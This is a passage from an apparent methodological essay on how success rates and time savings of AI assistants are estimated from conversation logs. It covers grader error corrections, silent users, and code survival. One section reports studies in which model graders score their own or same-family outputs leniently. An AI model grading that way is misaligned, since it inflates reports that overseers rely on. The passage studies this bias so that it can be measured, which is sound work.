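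Anthropic left out the 7.7% of sessions with no clear goal. That seems fair, since someone who is only looking around a project can't really fail. The exclusion also makes little difference to the results. If 30% of the remaining sessions were verified successes, counting the excluded ones as unsuccessful would lower the rate to about 28%.

The main finding was that people who knew more about the task succeeded more often. Claude rated each user's expertise from novice to expert, based on how precisely they gave instructions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them. The rating measures expertise in the subject of the task, so an accountant who has never programmed can be an expert when building an accounting tool. A session "hit trouble" if it contained strong evidence of failure along the way, and Anthropic counted such a session as abandoned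 if it failed without producing any code.

| Outcome | Novices | More expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success, all sessions | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success, all sessions | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after hitting trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| At least partial success after hitting trouble | 60% | 80–81% (intermediate and above) |
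| Abandoned after hitting trouble | 19% | 5–7% (everyone except novices) |

These rates come from comparing sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, month and subject, with users in software jobs separated from everyone else. Expertise wasn't assigned at random, so experts may still differ from novices in ways the comparison doesn't account for. Anthropic (2026) reported in March that more experienced Claude.ai users were more likely to get successful responses.

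The definition of success affects the measured success rate more than expertise does. Sessions by intermediate users and experts succeeded about 30% of the time by the strict measure and over 90% of the time by the loose one. Neither figure is the true success rate, because the loose measure includes people who got only part of what they wanted and the strict one leaves out successes that produced no hard evidence. By April 2026, about a fifth of sessions involved writing or data analysis, where there may be no tests to pass and nothing to commit.

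Verified success therefore depends partly on how much evidence people leave behind. In sessions that produced code, managers had slightly higher rates of verified success than software engineers. Anthropic suggests that managers may be better at directing an agent, or may be more likely to say when they have what they asked for. The results on expertise could have a similar problem, because asking Claude to run tests may both raise a user's expertise rating and create the evidence needed for verified success.

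The hard signs of success also differ in what they show. Passing tests are evidence that the code is correct, but only for what the tests cover, and Claude may have written the tests itself. A commit shows that someone kept the code, at least for the moment. Explicit confirmation shows that the user was satisfied. Two sessions can both be verified successes without having any of these signs in common.

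Anthropic also checked its graders' labels against telemetry, which includes automatic counts of lines changed. More than 90% of the sessions that the grader labelled as creating or modifying code showed lines added or deleted. Like the 2024 tests of Clio, this check covers only the kind of work, not whether it succeeded, so a session that added 500 lines of broken code would pass.

### What each measure captures

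None of these studies followed the output after the conversation to see whether anyone used it. Within a single session, a commit is the closest sign that someone used the output. *Working with AI* suggests that if many people keep using Copilot for an activity, it is probably helping them. That argument is reasonable for popular activities, but it doesn't show which conversations helped, and people may also return to a chatbot because it is free or pleasant to use.

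To learn about the wider goal, researchers can ask users, as Anthropic did in the survey it matched to their sessions. The answers can cover months of experience, which a log can't, but they are perceptions and describe AI use in general more than the result of any one conversation.

| Measure | Closest meaning | A case it could get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Economic Index success label | Completion | The summary covers the main terms, but the owner needed the exit clause. |
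| Copilot completion label | Full completion | A half-finished draft saves the user a day of work. |
| Thumbs and satisfaction ratings | Satisfaction | A pleased student has a wrong citation. |
| MonitrLLM outcome notes | The wider goal, as the user saw it at the time | The student finds the error a week later. |
| *PersonaCUABench* task result | Correctness | The agent books the right table for a dinner that the user then cancels. |
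| Judged success in Claude Code | The wider goal, as far as the session reveals it | The developer deletes the working code the next day. |
| Verified success in Claude Code | A mixture of correctness, use and satisfaction | A good report involves no tests or commits, and the user closes the window without comment. |

These differences also affect other calculations that use a success rate. Anthropic multiplies its estimates of time saved by the probability that Claude completed the task. The calculation still counts time saved on the summary if the café owner never reads it.

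## Errors in labels assigned by a model

When Claude labels 67% of conversations successful, it will have labeled some failed conversations as successful, which raises the rate, and some successful ones as failed, which lowers it. These errors cancel out only by chance.

### From the true rate to the observed rate

Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot for help and 620 of them get it. A grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 recognises 90% of the successes, which is 558 conversations. If its specificity is 0.7, it recognises 70% of the 380 failures and wrongly passes the other 114. It therefore reports 558 + 114 = 672 successes, or 67%. In general:

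observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Researchers have the observed rate and want the true one, so they rearrange the formula:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to model graders. The table below applies it to the two success rates from Anthropic's January report, 67% for Claude.ai and 49% for the API. The table's sensitivities and specificities are illustrative values, not measurements of Claude.

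| Sensitivity | Specificity | True rate if the grader reports 67% | True rate if the grader reports 49% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 62% | 32% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 43% | Impossible |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 78% | 48% |

None of these graders is extremely inaccurate, but the true rate behind the measured 67% ranges from 43% to 78% across them. One cell is impossible because a grader with a specificity of 0.5 passes half of all failures, so its measured rate can't fall below 50%.

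The direction of the error depends on the true rate. A grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 overstates any true rate below 75% and understates any above it, so it would make a weak model look better than it is and a strong model look worse. For very rare outcomes, false positives can outnumber true positives, which matters most for estimates of harm.

### Larger samples and reworded prompts

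With a million conversations, random sampling error on the 67% is only about a tenth of a percentage point either way. That margin covers only chance differences in which conversations Anthropic sampled. Grading ten million would shrink the margin but would not reduce the error from the grader's mistakes, because the grader would keep making the same mistakes at the same rates.

Rewording the prompt has a similar limitation. If three versions of the success question all produce about 67%, the result probably doesn't depend on the wording. But the model might take the café owner's "thanks" as a sign of success under all three versions and assign the same wrong label each time. Two prompts with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.5 could agree on every conversation and still overstate the true success rate by 24 points.

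Agreement with human annotators is better evidence that labels are correct. Celebi and Penczynski prompted four models with three codebooks that experimental economists had written for human annotators, varying the amount of information, the formatting and the wording. The models agreed with human annotators 82% to 88% of the time.

A single agreement figure doesn't show which way a grader's mistakes go. Suppose 60% of conversations succeed and a grader labels 85% of them correctly. The measured success rate would be 75% if every mistake were a failure labeled as a success, and 45% if every mistake were a success labeled as a failure. Correcting the rate requires knowing the grader's sensitivity and specificity separately.

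### Errors that differ between groups

Anthropic calls its labels directionally accurate, and there is a good argument for trusting comparisons more than levels. If the grader's error rates are the same for two groups, then:

observed difference = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true difference

The measured difference between two groups is the true difference multiplied by Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. With a J of 0.6, a true difference of 10 points appears as 6, but the grader still ranks the groups correctly.

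This argument fails if the grader's error rates differ between Claude.ai and the API. The grader may miss more successes in API records because they lack a user's reaction. Suppose the true success rate is 62% for both, and the grader labels 30% of failures as successes in both. If it recognises 90% of successes on Claude.ai but only 61% in API records, the measured success rates will be 67% and 49%, the same as Anthropic reported.

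Unequal error rates can also reverse a comparison. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had two large models grade the answers that two smaller models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, gave to biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the graders put it about 12 points behind. Mistral Large, one of the graders, had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, which is barely better than guessing.

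Fiedler then corrected the results using the same error rates for both models. This made the results worse, and Gemma now appeared 22 to 33 points behind. The correction divides by J, so a small J magnifies any difference between the assumed error rates and the real ones. Researchers who compare two groups therefore need to measure the grader's error rates in each group.

The Claude Code study compares occupations, and some may leave more hard signs of success than others. Suppose managers and engineers both succeed in 60% of sessions, but a hard sign appears in 50% of the managers' successes and 45% of the engineers'. The verified success rates would be 30% and 27%, and managers would look slightly better at directing an agent only because they said more often that it had worked.

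The same problem could bias comparisons in favour of software workers. In sessions that produced code, Anthropic found verified success rates of 34% for people in software-related occupations and 29% for others. On the looser measure of at least partial success, which doesn't require hard evidence, the rates were 89% and 88%. The gap in verified success may exist only because software workers run more tests and commit more of their work. But a real difference could also be hard to see on the looser measure, because nearly everyone passes it.

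### Expertise and success from the same transcript

The Claude Code study's main finding, that more expert users succeed more often, relies on two labels that Claude assigned after reading the same transcript. Some of the cues for the two labels overlap. The expertise rating took into account whether Claude tended to correct the user, and a session in which Claude keeps correcting the user is probably going badly. The outcome might also influence the rating directly, since a reader who knows that a project collapsed may judge the instructions vague in hindsight.

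A small influence of this kind could produce a large correlation. Suppose expertise has no effect on success and 30% of sessions succeed, but Claude rates the user an expert in 50% of successful sessions and 30% of failed ones. Among 1,000 sessions, the rated experts would have 150 successes and 210 failures, a success rate of 42%. Everyone else would have 150 successes and 490 failures, a rate of 23%, and the difference would be due entirely to the labels.

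The overlap could also hide part of a real effect. A user who corrects Claude looks more expert, but the study's failure grader counts pushback from the user as a sign of trouble. An expert who catches every mistake could therefore get both a high expertise rating and a strong failure signal. It isn't clear which influence is larger.

Anthropic's comparison of similar sessions helps account for the possibility that experts choose different tasks. However, the outcome of a session could still influence Claude's rating of the user's expertise within every group of matched sessions. Claude also inferred several of the matching variables, including the user's occupation, from the transcript.

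The telemetry check covers only the kind of work, not the expertise rating or the success label. Its figure of over 90% is based on sessions that Claude had already labelled as coding, so it is neither a sensitivity nor a specificity and doesn't show how many coding sessions Claude missed. Anthropic also reports that its graders agreed with a stronger reference model on the majority of sessions. The stronger model might grade more carefully, but it uses the same transcripts, and the same cues could lead it to the same errors.

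By the study's automatic counts, each prompt in a typical novice session led to about five actions and 600 words of output from Claude, compared with about 12 actions and 3,200 words in expert sessions. The expertise rating therefore corresponds to a real difference in how sessions ran, though not necessarily in how they ended. The finding on abandoned sessions is somewhat stronger evidence, because a session counted as abandoned only if it was labeled a failure and contained no new code.

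A measure of experience from outside the transcript avoids much of the problem. Anthropic's March 2026 report on Claude usage used signup dates, which can't depend on how a conversation went. People who had signed up at least six months earlier had a success rate about 5 percentage points higher than newer users. The difference was about 3 points among people doing the same task, and about 4 after also accounting for the model, country and type of use.

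These differences are much smaller than the gap of at least 13 points between novices and intermediate users in Claude Code. The two aren't directly comparable, because an expert accountant may be new to Claude, and people who got poor results may have left before six months. Long-standing users may also write in ways that make Claude more likely to label their conversations successful. Still, the smaller differences are a reason to suspect that shared cues inflate the larger gap. Anthropic could test this by rating expertise from the user's first message alone, or from that person's other sessions, so that the grader doesn't see how the session ended.

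### Claude grading Claude

Anthropic uses Claude models to grade the work of Claude models. In the January report, Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded conversations that had mostly used the same model. If a model grades its own work leniently, it will label more failures as successes, which lowers its specificity and inflates the estimated success rate.

A model that gives its own answers high scores isn't necessarily being lenient, because those answers may be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares the model's scores for its own answers with separate "gold" judgments of their quality. *Play Favorites* (2025) also adjusts for quality, and still finds that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers. GPT and Claude judges also gave higher scores to other models from their own family. But two weaker Claude models showed almost no preference for their own answers, and Llama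 3 8B marked its own answers down.

Other results on whether judges favour models from their own family are also mixed. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared how often each judge preferred a smaller model from its own family with how often other judges preferred that model. The Gemma judge preferred its family's model 3.8 percentage points more often than the other judges did and the Llama judge 2.6 points more often, but the Qwen judge did so 2.8 points less often. In Fiedler's biology test, one of the graders that underestimated Gemma 3 was a Gemma model.

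In most of this research, models score or compare written answers, a different task from deciding whether a long conversation succeeded. Grading against a list of criteria is closer to the second task, and *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites a study by Pombal and colleagues that found same-family preference in that kind of grading too.

A bias of a few points would be small compared with the 35-point range in the table of possible true rates. It would matter more in a comparison between Claude and a competitor, or between an old Claude model and a new one. Anthropic could check for this bias by running an open-weight model from another family on its own servers and having both it and Claude grade the same conversations. If their grades differed, someone would still have to find out which were right.

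### Different models, different conclusions

The choice of grader can change a study's conclusions. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) had 18 models repeat 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social science datasets, producing 13 million labels. They used these labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether one party's manifestos express more right-wing economic positions than another's, and compared each conclusion with the one drawn from human labels.

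Labels from the best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, and labels from small models about half the time. Missing a real difference was more common than finding a false one. When a real difference was correctly detected, its estimated size was often wrong. Error rates were highest, near 70%, for results close to the usual threshold for statistical significance.

By choosing among models and a few paraphrased prompts, Baumann and colleagues could produce a false positive for 94% of the hypotheses where no difference existed, and reverse the direction of a real difference in 68% of cases. Yet the choice of prompt accounted for less than 1% of the variation in errors that their analysis could explain. Rewording a prompt can make little difference on average but still change a borderline result. A dishonest researcher can therefore try several versions and report only the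 one that gives the desired answer.

The models in the study are from 2025 or earlier, and current ones probably make fewer labelling mistakes. That should reduce the risk of false conclusions but not remove it, since even highly accurate models sometimes led to them. The risk was no lower for tasks on which people agreed more.

Company log studies are unlikely to miss real differences for lack of data, but their size makes it easier for small differences in grader error to produce false positives. Suppose two groups of 500,000 conversations each have a true success rate of 62%. If the grader's specificity is 0.70 for one group and 0.69 for the other, the observed rates will differ by about 0.4 points. That is about four standard errors, so a standard test would report a highly significant difference even though the true success rates are equal.

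### New graders and false trends

Companies replace their graders as better models come out, and a new grader can make it look as though users have changed. Anthropic's reports include an example. Anthropic labels a conversation "automated" if the user mostly delegates the task to Claude, and "augmented" if the two work together or the user is learning.

For its September 2025 report, Anthropic switched graders from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Sonnet 4. As a check, it also ran the old grader on the new conversations, and the automated share came out 4 points lower than with the new one. In January 2026, Anthropic switched to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and reported that the automated share had fallen 4 points since August.

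| Month of the conversations | Grader | Automated share |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 45% |
| August 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 49% |
| November 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45% |

The reported 4-point fall between August and November is the same size as the difference between two graders on the August conversations, so the change of grader could account for all of it. Users may also have become more collaborative, and Anthropic suggests that new product features encouraged this. Anthropic mentions the change of grader in a footnote and says such effects tend to be modest. A 4-point effect is generally modest, but here it is as large as the reported change.

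In both reports, Anthropic noted that the shift appeared across many occupations. That makes a change in the mix of tasks a less likely explanation, but a new grader could still explain the shift, since it would also affect every occupation.

The remedy is to grade some of the old conversations with the new model, before the company deletes them, and compare the labels. Anthropic's Claude Code study avoided the problem by using Claude Sonnet 4.6 for sessions from all seven months. However, a fixed grader's error rates can still change as the conversations change. If newer models fail in less obvious ways, the grader's specificity might fall from 0.7 to 0.6. If the true success rate stayed at 62%, the observed rate would then rise from 67% to 71%.

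### Correcting the rate with human labels

To measure a grader's errors, researchers can compare a small sample of its labels with labels from people. The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw a random sample from the conversations under study.
2. Have people label each one without knowing the grader's answer.
3. Run the grader on the same conversations.
4. Use the disagreements to correct the grader's rate for the full set.

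One way to do the last step is to calculate sensitivity and specificity from the sample and put them into the formula for the true rate. Lee and colleagues add a confidence interval based on this variance:

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Here p is the observed rate, θ the corrected rate, q₁ the sensitivity and q₀ the specificity. The grader labels n conversations, and people label m₁ successes and m₀ failures. With a million conversations the first term is close to zero, but the other two shrink only if people label more. The denominator is the square of J, so a poor grader widens the interval sharply. Lee and colleagues tested this method in simulations, with small adjustments for limited samples. Its 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while intervals that ignored the grader's errors almost never did.

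Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects the rate without estimating sensitivity or specificity. Suppose people label 200 random conversations and find that 58% succeeded, while the grader passes 65% of the same 200. The grader's rate is 7 points too high, so researchers subtract 7 points from its 67% rate for the full million conversations and get 60%.

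A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human labels instead:

estimated rate = human rate in the sample + λ × (grader's rate overall − grader's rate in the sample)

In this example, the grader passes 67% of all conversations but only 65% of the sample, which suggests that the sample contains slightly too few successes. PPI++ multiplies this two-point gap by a weight, λ, and adds the result to the human figure of 58%. The weight depends on how well the grader's labels track the human ones. A λ of 1 gives 60%, the same as the original method, and a λ of 0.64 gives 59.3%. If the grader is no better than guessing, λ falls to about zero and the estimate depends almost entirely on the human labels.

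The methods differ a good deal in precision. The table gives each method's approximate 95% margin of error, assuming 200 randomly chosen human labels, a true rate of 62%, and enough graded conversations that their sampling error is negligible.

| Method | Sensitivity 0.9, specificity 0.7 | Both 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±6.7 points | ±6.7 points |
| Correction with sensitivity and specificity | ±8.5 points | ±3.4 points |
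| PPI++ | ±5.3 points | ±3.0 points |

With the weaker grader, correcting a million labels by the older formula gives a less precise estimate than using the 200 human labels alone. Lee and colleagues found the same for all seven models they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, although Claude Opus 4.6 was almost accurate enough to help. On an easier benchmark, even the small GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. With PPI++, the weaker grader's million labels add about as much precision as 125 extra human labels would, which is a useful but modest gain.

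The older correction formula assumes that the grader's error rates are the same in the labelled sample as in the full set, but the success rates can differ, so researchers can label extra failures to measure specificity more precisely. Standard prediction-powered inference assumes that the labelled conversations are representative of the full set, including in how often they succeed. Both corrections treat human labels as the truth, which is doubtful for task completion, given how little people agreed when they labelled WildChat conversations.

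Correction methods can also miss real effects or misstate their size. Baumann and colleagues found that two methods for correcting regressions brought false positives down to the expected level but increased missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. Using just 100 human labels and no model labels kept false positives to around 10%. In Fiedler's biology comparison, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 14 points instead of 4.8. Fiedler recommends publishing sensitivity, specificity and J for each group, and making weaker claims when J is low instead of looking for a method that gives a better answer.

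### Why the labelled sample is hard to draw

Privacy rules mostly prevent the first step, drawing a random sample for people to read. Anthropic validated its success label on conversations with user feedback because it had permission to read those, and it acknowledges that they aren't fully representative.

Prediction-powered inference would be unreliable with a sample of conversations that users chose to rate, since people who send feedback may be unusually pleased or annoyed. The older formula would still work if the sample had a different success rate, but only if the grader's error rates were the same as in other conversations. They may differ, because users who rate a conversation may also be more likely to write "that's wrong" in the chat, which would make failures easier to recognise. The grader's specificity would then be higher in the sample than for users who say thanks and leave.

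Using public data avoids the privacy problem. Anthropic took many of the published examples in its Claude Code study from SWE-chat, a public dataset of sessions with coding agents. People could label those sessions to measure the grader's errors. But the results might not hold for private sessions, just as some questions that worked on WildChat failed on Claude conversations. Long coding sessions would also be slow and difficult to label.

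Users could provide the labels instead. Anthropic has already matched survey answers to sessions without letting researchers read them. It could ask a random sample of users whether a recent session gave them what they needed, compare their answers with Claude's labels inside the privacy system, and release only four counts: both yes, both no, and the two kinds of disagreement. Researchers could calculate sensitivity and specificity from those counts. Some users wouldn't reply, and others would call a wrong answer a success because they hadn't noticed the error. But users know what they wanted, which neither Claude nor a human reader can reliably learn from the transcript.

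## Outcomes that happen after the conversation ends

Most people leave a chatbot without saying whether its answer worked. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied about 6,300 conversations between 372 Google developers and the company's internal coding assistant. The developers clicked thumbs up or thumbs down in only 2% of them. In about a third of the conversations, the developer sent a single message and so never replied to the assistant's answer. A model classified only about 8% of the developers' messages as positive or negative.

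Silence is hard to interpret because satisfied users and users who give up both stop replying. One student in the MonitrLLM pilot told Ojewale and colleagues after a long coding session that it was "too much work to continue troubleshooting so I stopped". Other users leave before there is any outcome to report. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026) covers 67 cases of people asking a chatbot what to buy. In 49 of them the user sent no relevant follow-up, and in the other 18 no user said whether they had bought anything or decided not to.

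### Rules for reading silence

A grader needs a rule for conversations that end before the outcome is known. METR's grader counts a task as a success if the user moves on without complaint, and it is instructed to assume failure if the model tries and fails and the user then exits. The prompt has no explicit rule for a user who exits without comment after a reply that looks finished. The grader tends to assume success when people quit silently, which inflates METR's estimates of time saved from the same transcripts.

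METR's prompt also gives no credit for a feature that the user requests and then abandons for another. The grader therefore has to judge whether a user who changes topic had finished with the earlier request or given up on it, which the transcript may not show. Another MonitrLLM student got frustrated and switched to simple tasks that they knew ChatGPT could do well. If the student didn't complain first, METR's grader could easily mistake the switch for success. METR compared the grader's time estimates with 34 human estimates, but didn't separately check how well it distinguished successes from failures.

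The coding company Cursor has a model read users' reactions to its agent (Heule and Katz, *Continually improving our agent harness*). *TRACE* (Zhao, Misra and Pandey, 2026) presents an Amazon system that searches logs for dissatisfied users. Potts and Sudhof had a model label failures in 100,000 WildChat conversations (*Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, 2026). *Learning through Discernment* (2026) studies a small model that learns from how users react to it.

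| Source | User moves on to something new | User leaves without comment |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Success, unless the user dropped the request | Failure if the attempt failed, otherwise no explicit rule |
| Heule and Katz | Strong sign of success | Not mentioned |
| Zhao and colleagues | Possible sign that the user gave up | Sign of dissatisfaction |
| Potts and Sudhof | Not mentioned | Failure if the last answer fell short |
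| *Learning through Discernment* | No clear verdict | No clear verdict |

Amazon's rule is weaker in practice than in the table. The examples of abandonment in its prompt, "Never mind" and "Forget it", are both things the user says. The scoring code gives abandonment a weight of 0.5, but a session needs a score of 0.7 to be flagged, so abandonment alone can't trigger a flag.

Potts and Sudhof call their category "the walkaway". Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed on only 49% of conversations when they applied it from transcripts alone, a score of 0.16 after correcting for chance agreement. Agreement rose to 91% when both models worked from a shared list of signals instead of the transcript. Some of that improvement may come from sharing the list, since both models could repeat any mistakes in it.

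By the final labels, 79% of failures drew no visible reaction from the user. But 63% of the conversations had only one user message, and in longer conversations about half of failures drew no visible reaction. Potts and Sudhof also had newer models answer 2,000 of the single-message requests. The failure rate fell from 42% to under 10%, and the great majority of the remaining failures were still invisible. That last result means little, because no user saw the new answers or had a chance to object to them.

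### Three kinds of missing data

Whether a rule for handling logs that don't reveal the outcome is reasonable depends on why the outcome is missing. Statisticians distinguish three cases, following a 1976 paper by Donald Rubin. Let Y be 1 if the user got what they wanted and 0 if not. Let X be everything the log shows about the conversation, such as its task and length. Let R be 1 if the log reveals the outcome and 0 if not.

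1. Missing completely at random: Pr(R = 1 | Y, X) = Pr(R = 1). The gaps have nothing to do with the conversation, as when a software fault deletes the last message from a random tenth of chats.
2. Missing at random: Pr(R = 1 | Y, X) = Pr(R = 1 | X). Observed features explain the gaps. Programmers might comment on results more often than people planning holidays, but within each group, success makes no difference to who comments.
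3. Missing not at random: Pr(R = 1 | Y, X) still depends on Y. Among conversations that look alike in the log, those that succeeded are more or less likely to reveal their outcome than those that failed.

Abandoned conversations almost certainly belong in the third case, because the outcome is one of the main reasons people write again or don't. A developer may paste in the error message if the program crashes, but has little reason to write again if it runs. The task and the length of the chat explain some of the difference in who writes again, but of two users with the same task and equally plausible answers, one may leave because the answer worked and the other because it failed. Nobody can test this from the log alone, since the test requires the missing outcomes.

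The direction of the distortion is less clear. Silent users succeeded more often than the rest if unhappy users tend to complain, but less often if unhappy users tend to leave without saying so. Both probably happen, and the balance may differ between a coding agent and a recipe chatbot.

In SWE-chat, the public dataset of coding sessions, a session's outcome affects whether it is recorded. The logging tool saves a session alongside the code that the developer commits, so a session never reaches the dataset if the developer throws away everything the agent wrote (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, *SWE-chat*, 2026). A model gave the recorded sessions an average success score of 73.2 out of 100. If these missing sessions were 10% of the true total and each scored zero, the average would be 65.9. If they were 30%, it would be 51.2.

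### How far silence can move a success rate

Suppose a grader reads 1,000 conversations and finds clear success in 300, clear failure in 100 and neither in the other 600. If all the silent users failed, the success rate is 30%. If they all succeeded, it is 90%. Writing s for the share of silent conversations that succeeded:

success rate = 0.30 + 0.60 × s

Without further assumptions, the log cannot narrow the range beyond 30% to 90%, no matter how large the sample is and even if all the clear labels are correct.

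Anthropic's January figure for Claude.ai was 67%. If a grader reported the same figure for these 1,000 conversations, that would imply an s of (0.67 − 0.30) / 0.60, or about 62%. This value could result from the grader guessing the outcome of each silent conversation, without anyone choosing 62% or knowing about it.

| Assumption about the 600 silent conversations | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 30–90% |
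| All succeeded | 90% |
| All failed | 30% |
| They succeeded as often as the other 400 | 75% |
| They succeeded as often as the others of the same task type | 78% |
| They succeeded no more often than the other 400 | 30–75% |
| They succeeded no less often than the other 400 | 75–90% |
| 150 succeeded and 120 failed, judging by other evidence in the log | 45–78% |

The 75% estimate assumes outcomes are missing completely at random, so it uses the success rate among the clear conversations, 300 out of 400. The 78% estimate assumes they are missing at random within each of two task types. Say 400 of the conversations are about coding, with 120 clear successes and 80 clear failures, and the other 600 have 180 clear successes and 20 clear failures. The success rates among clear cases are 60% and 90%, and weighting them by the number of conversations of each type gives 78%. Both estimates look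 precise only because they ignore that unhappy users behave differently.

It is easier to defend an assumption about whether silent users succeeded more or less often than the others, but there are reasonable arguments for both. A reported 67% is consistent with silent users having succeeded less often, but not with the view that unhappy users complain and happy ones leave without comment. A company that publishes 67% should be able to explain why it believes silent users succeeded less often.

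Other evidence in the log makes that argument unnecessary for some conversations. In the table's last row, 150 silent coding sessions contain the hard signs used for verified success, such as passing tests, and another 120 end right after an error the agent never fixed. That narrows the range from 60 points to 33. Classifying the remaining 330 conversations requires information from outside the log.

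### Asking silent users

The most direct way to get that information is to pick silent users at random and ask them. Imagine that a company contacts 200 of the 600 a week later, 100 reply, and 70 of those say they got what they needed. The other 100 might all have failed or all have succeeded, so s is between 35% and 85%, and the overall success rate is between 51% and 81%, before allowing for sampling error. The range is half as wide as before because half the people replied. In general:

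width of the range = share silent × share who don't reply

Users are selected at random to get the question, but they decide whether to answer it. If the people who replied are typical, the success rate is 72%. The same replies would also fit a success rate of 62%, with s at 54%, if successful users were twice as likely to reply as unsuccessful ones.

Pursuing a few people persistently is therefore better than sending one email to everyone. If the company emailed all 600 silent users and 10% replied, the range would still be 54 points wide. If it chose 50 of them and got answers from 45, by calling or paying them, nonresponse would add only 6 points to the range. Sampling error would add roughly 8 more on each side, for a total width of about 22 points.

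The timing of the question also matters. The café owner can't tell five minutes after the chat whether the contract summary was good enough. After a year they would know about the renewal clause, but they might not remember the chat and may have closed their account. Asking about the summary could also change the outcome if it prompts the owner to reread the contract.

### Surveys linked to usage

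Anthropic invited a random sample of Claude users to take a survey for its June 2026 Economic Index, and linked the survey to the sessions of about 9,700 people. Of those who responded, 86% said that AI had made them faster, 82% that it had widened what they could do, and 69% that it had improved the quality of their work. But these answers are about AI in general, so someone can truthfully report that AI makes them faster even after a week in which it failed them four times out of ten.

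Anthropic acknowledges that people who completed the survey may differ from those who didn't. Women made up 12% of the linked sample. Managers were 23% of respondents, although management tasks account for 4% of sessions, partly because managers use Claude for other work. Anthropic also dropped anyone with fewer than five sessions to reduce noise in its measures of how each person uses Claude. That is sensible for studying habits, but it excludes people who tried Claude twice, got poor answers and left, who are among the most important people to include when estimating success.

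One advantage of linking over an ordinary survey is that the company also has logs for people who didn't answer. It could check whether their sessions were shorter or hit more errors, and give more weight to respondents whose sessions resembled theirs. This corrects for nonresponse if outcomes are missing at random. It wouldn't work if, among people with similar sessions, those Claude had failed to help were less willing to answer a survey from the company that makes it.

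### Whether the code survives

Unlike a contract summary, code leaves a record of whether the user kept it. Cursor calculates a "Keep Rate", the fraction of the agent's proposed changes that remain in the user's codebase after fixed intervals. Users don't have to answer a question, so there is no nonresponse in the usual sense, and changes they reject immediately still count against the agent.

In the SWE-chat sessions where researchers could match code to commits, 59% of the lines that agents wrote survived into a commit. Users chose not to keep most of the rest. Counting deleted code as wasted could overstate the waste if users rewrote the agent's ideas themselves, but in a check of 100 deleted pieces of code, 92 didn't reappear in the commit in any form. A high survival rate is harder to interpret. The rate was 65% when the agent wrote nearly all the committed code and 56% when the human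 and the agent shared the work. Baumann and colleagues point out that the agent may have done better when it worked alone, or users may have checked its code less carefully.

Researchers can track for months whether committed code survives. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tracked 648,959 lines from 2,794 accepted pull requests in open-source projects, some from agents and some from people. With every pull request weighted equally, agents' lines were about 17% less likely than human lines in the same project to be changed at any given time. With every line weighted equally, a few huge pull requests dominated, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

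Developers edit working code to add features, so a change doesn't necessarily mean that the code failed. Only about 36% of the commits that modified agents' code were bug fixes, compared with 33% for human code. A temporary script may also be deleted after it has done its job, while code in an abandoned project stays unchanged even if the user was unhappy with it. The study also starts from accepted code, so it leaves out the work that people discarded.

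Published studies disagree about whether agents' code lasts longer than human code, partly because they measure it differently. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) reports 88 versions of the same analysis. For agents that work under a developer's supervision, mostly GitHub Copilot, the choice of version changed the size of the difference but almost never its direction. For Devin, an agent that works with less supervision, the result depended on how the analysis treated lines of code. When it treated every line as independent, Devin's code was changed sooner than human code in 15 of 22 comparisons across projects. When it accounted for one commit often changing many lines in the same project, that number fell to 3, no more than when the labels were shuffled at random.

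Survival is therefore more useful for comparing two versions of an agent, when it is measured the same way on similar projects, than for estimating how often either succeeds. Cursor uses its Keep Rate this way in experiments that give users different versions.

### Retries in later sessions

Someone who makes the same request again the next day probably didn't get what they needed the first time. A company that linked each person's sessions could catch the retries that METR's grader missed, and work that a later session undid. If 90 of the 600 silent users in the example repeated their request within a week, and all 90 had failed the first time, the highest possible success rate would fall from 90% to 81%.

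The lowest figure would stay at 30%, because not retrying isn't evidence of success. A user who gave up may have tried another chatbot, asked a colleague or dropped the task. The grader also has to distinguish retries from routine requests, and it will sometimes mistake a routine request for a retry. For example, a café owner who asks for a contract summary every January may be pleased with every summary.

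Retries also come only from people who are still willing to use the product. If a chatbot became bad enough to drive users away, its retry rate could fall while its failure rate rose. Many people who leave may have other reasons, though. Nam and colleagues checked whether developers who had sounded happier over four weeks were more likely to use the assistant in the next four, and found a correlation of only 0.15, so coming back is a weak sign of satisfaction.

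## Estimating how much time was saved

Conversation logs don't show how long a task would have taken without AI, or how long the user worked on it outside the chat. The main studies therefore have models estimate the time without AI, the time with AI, or both, to calculate the ratio between them.

### Anthropic's two questions

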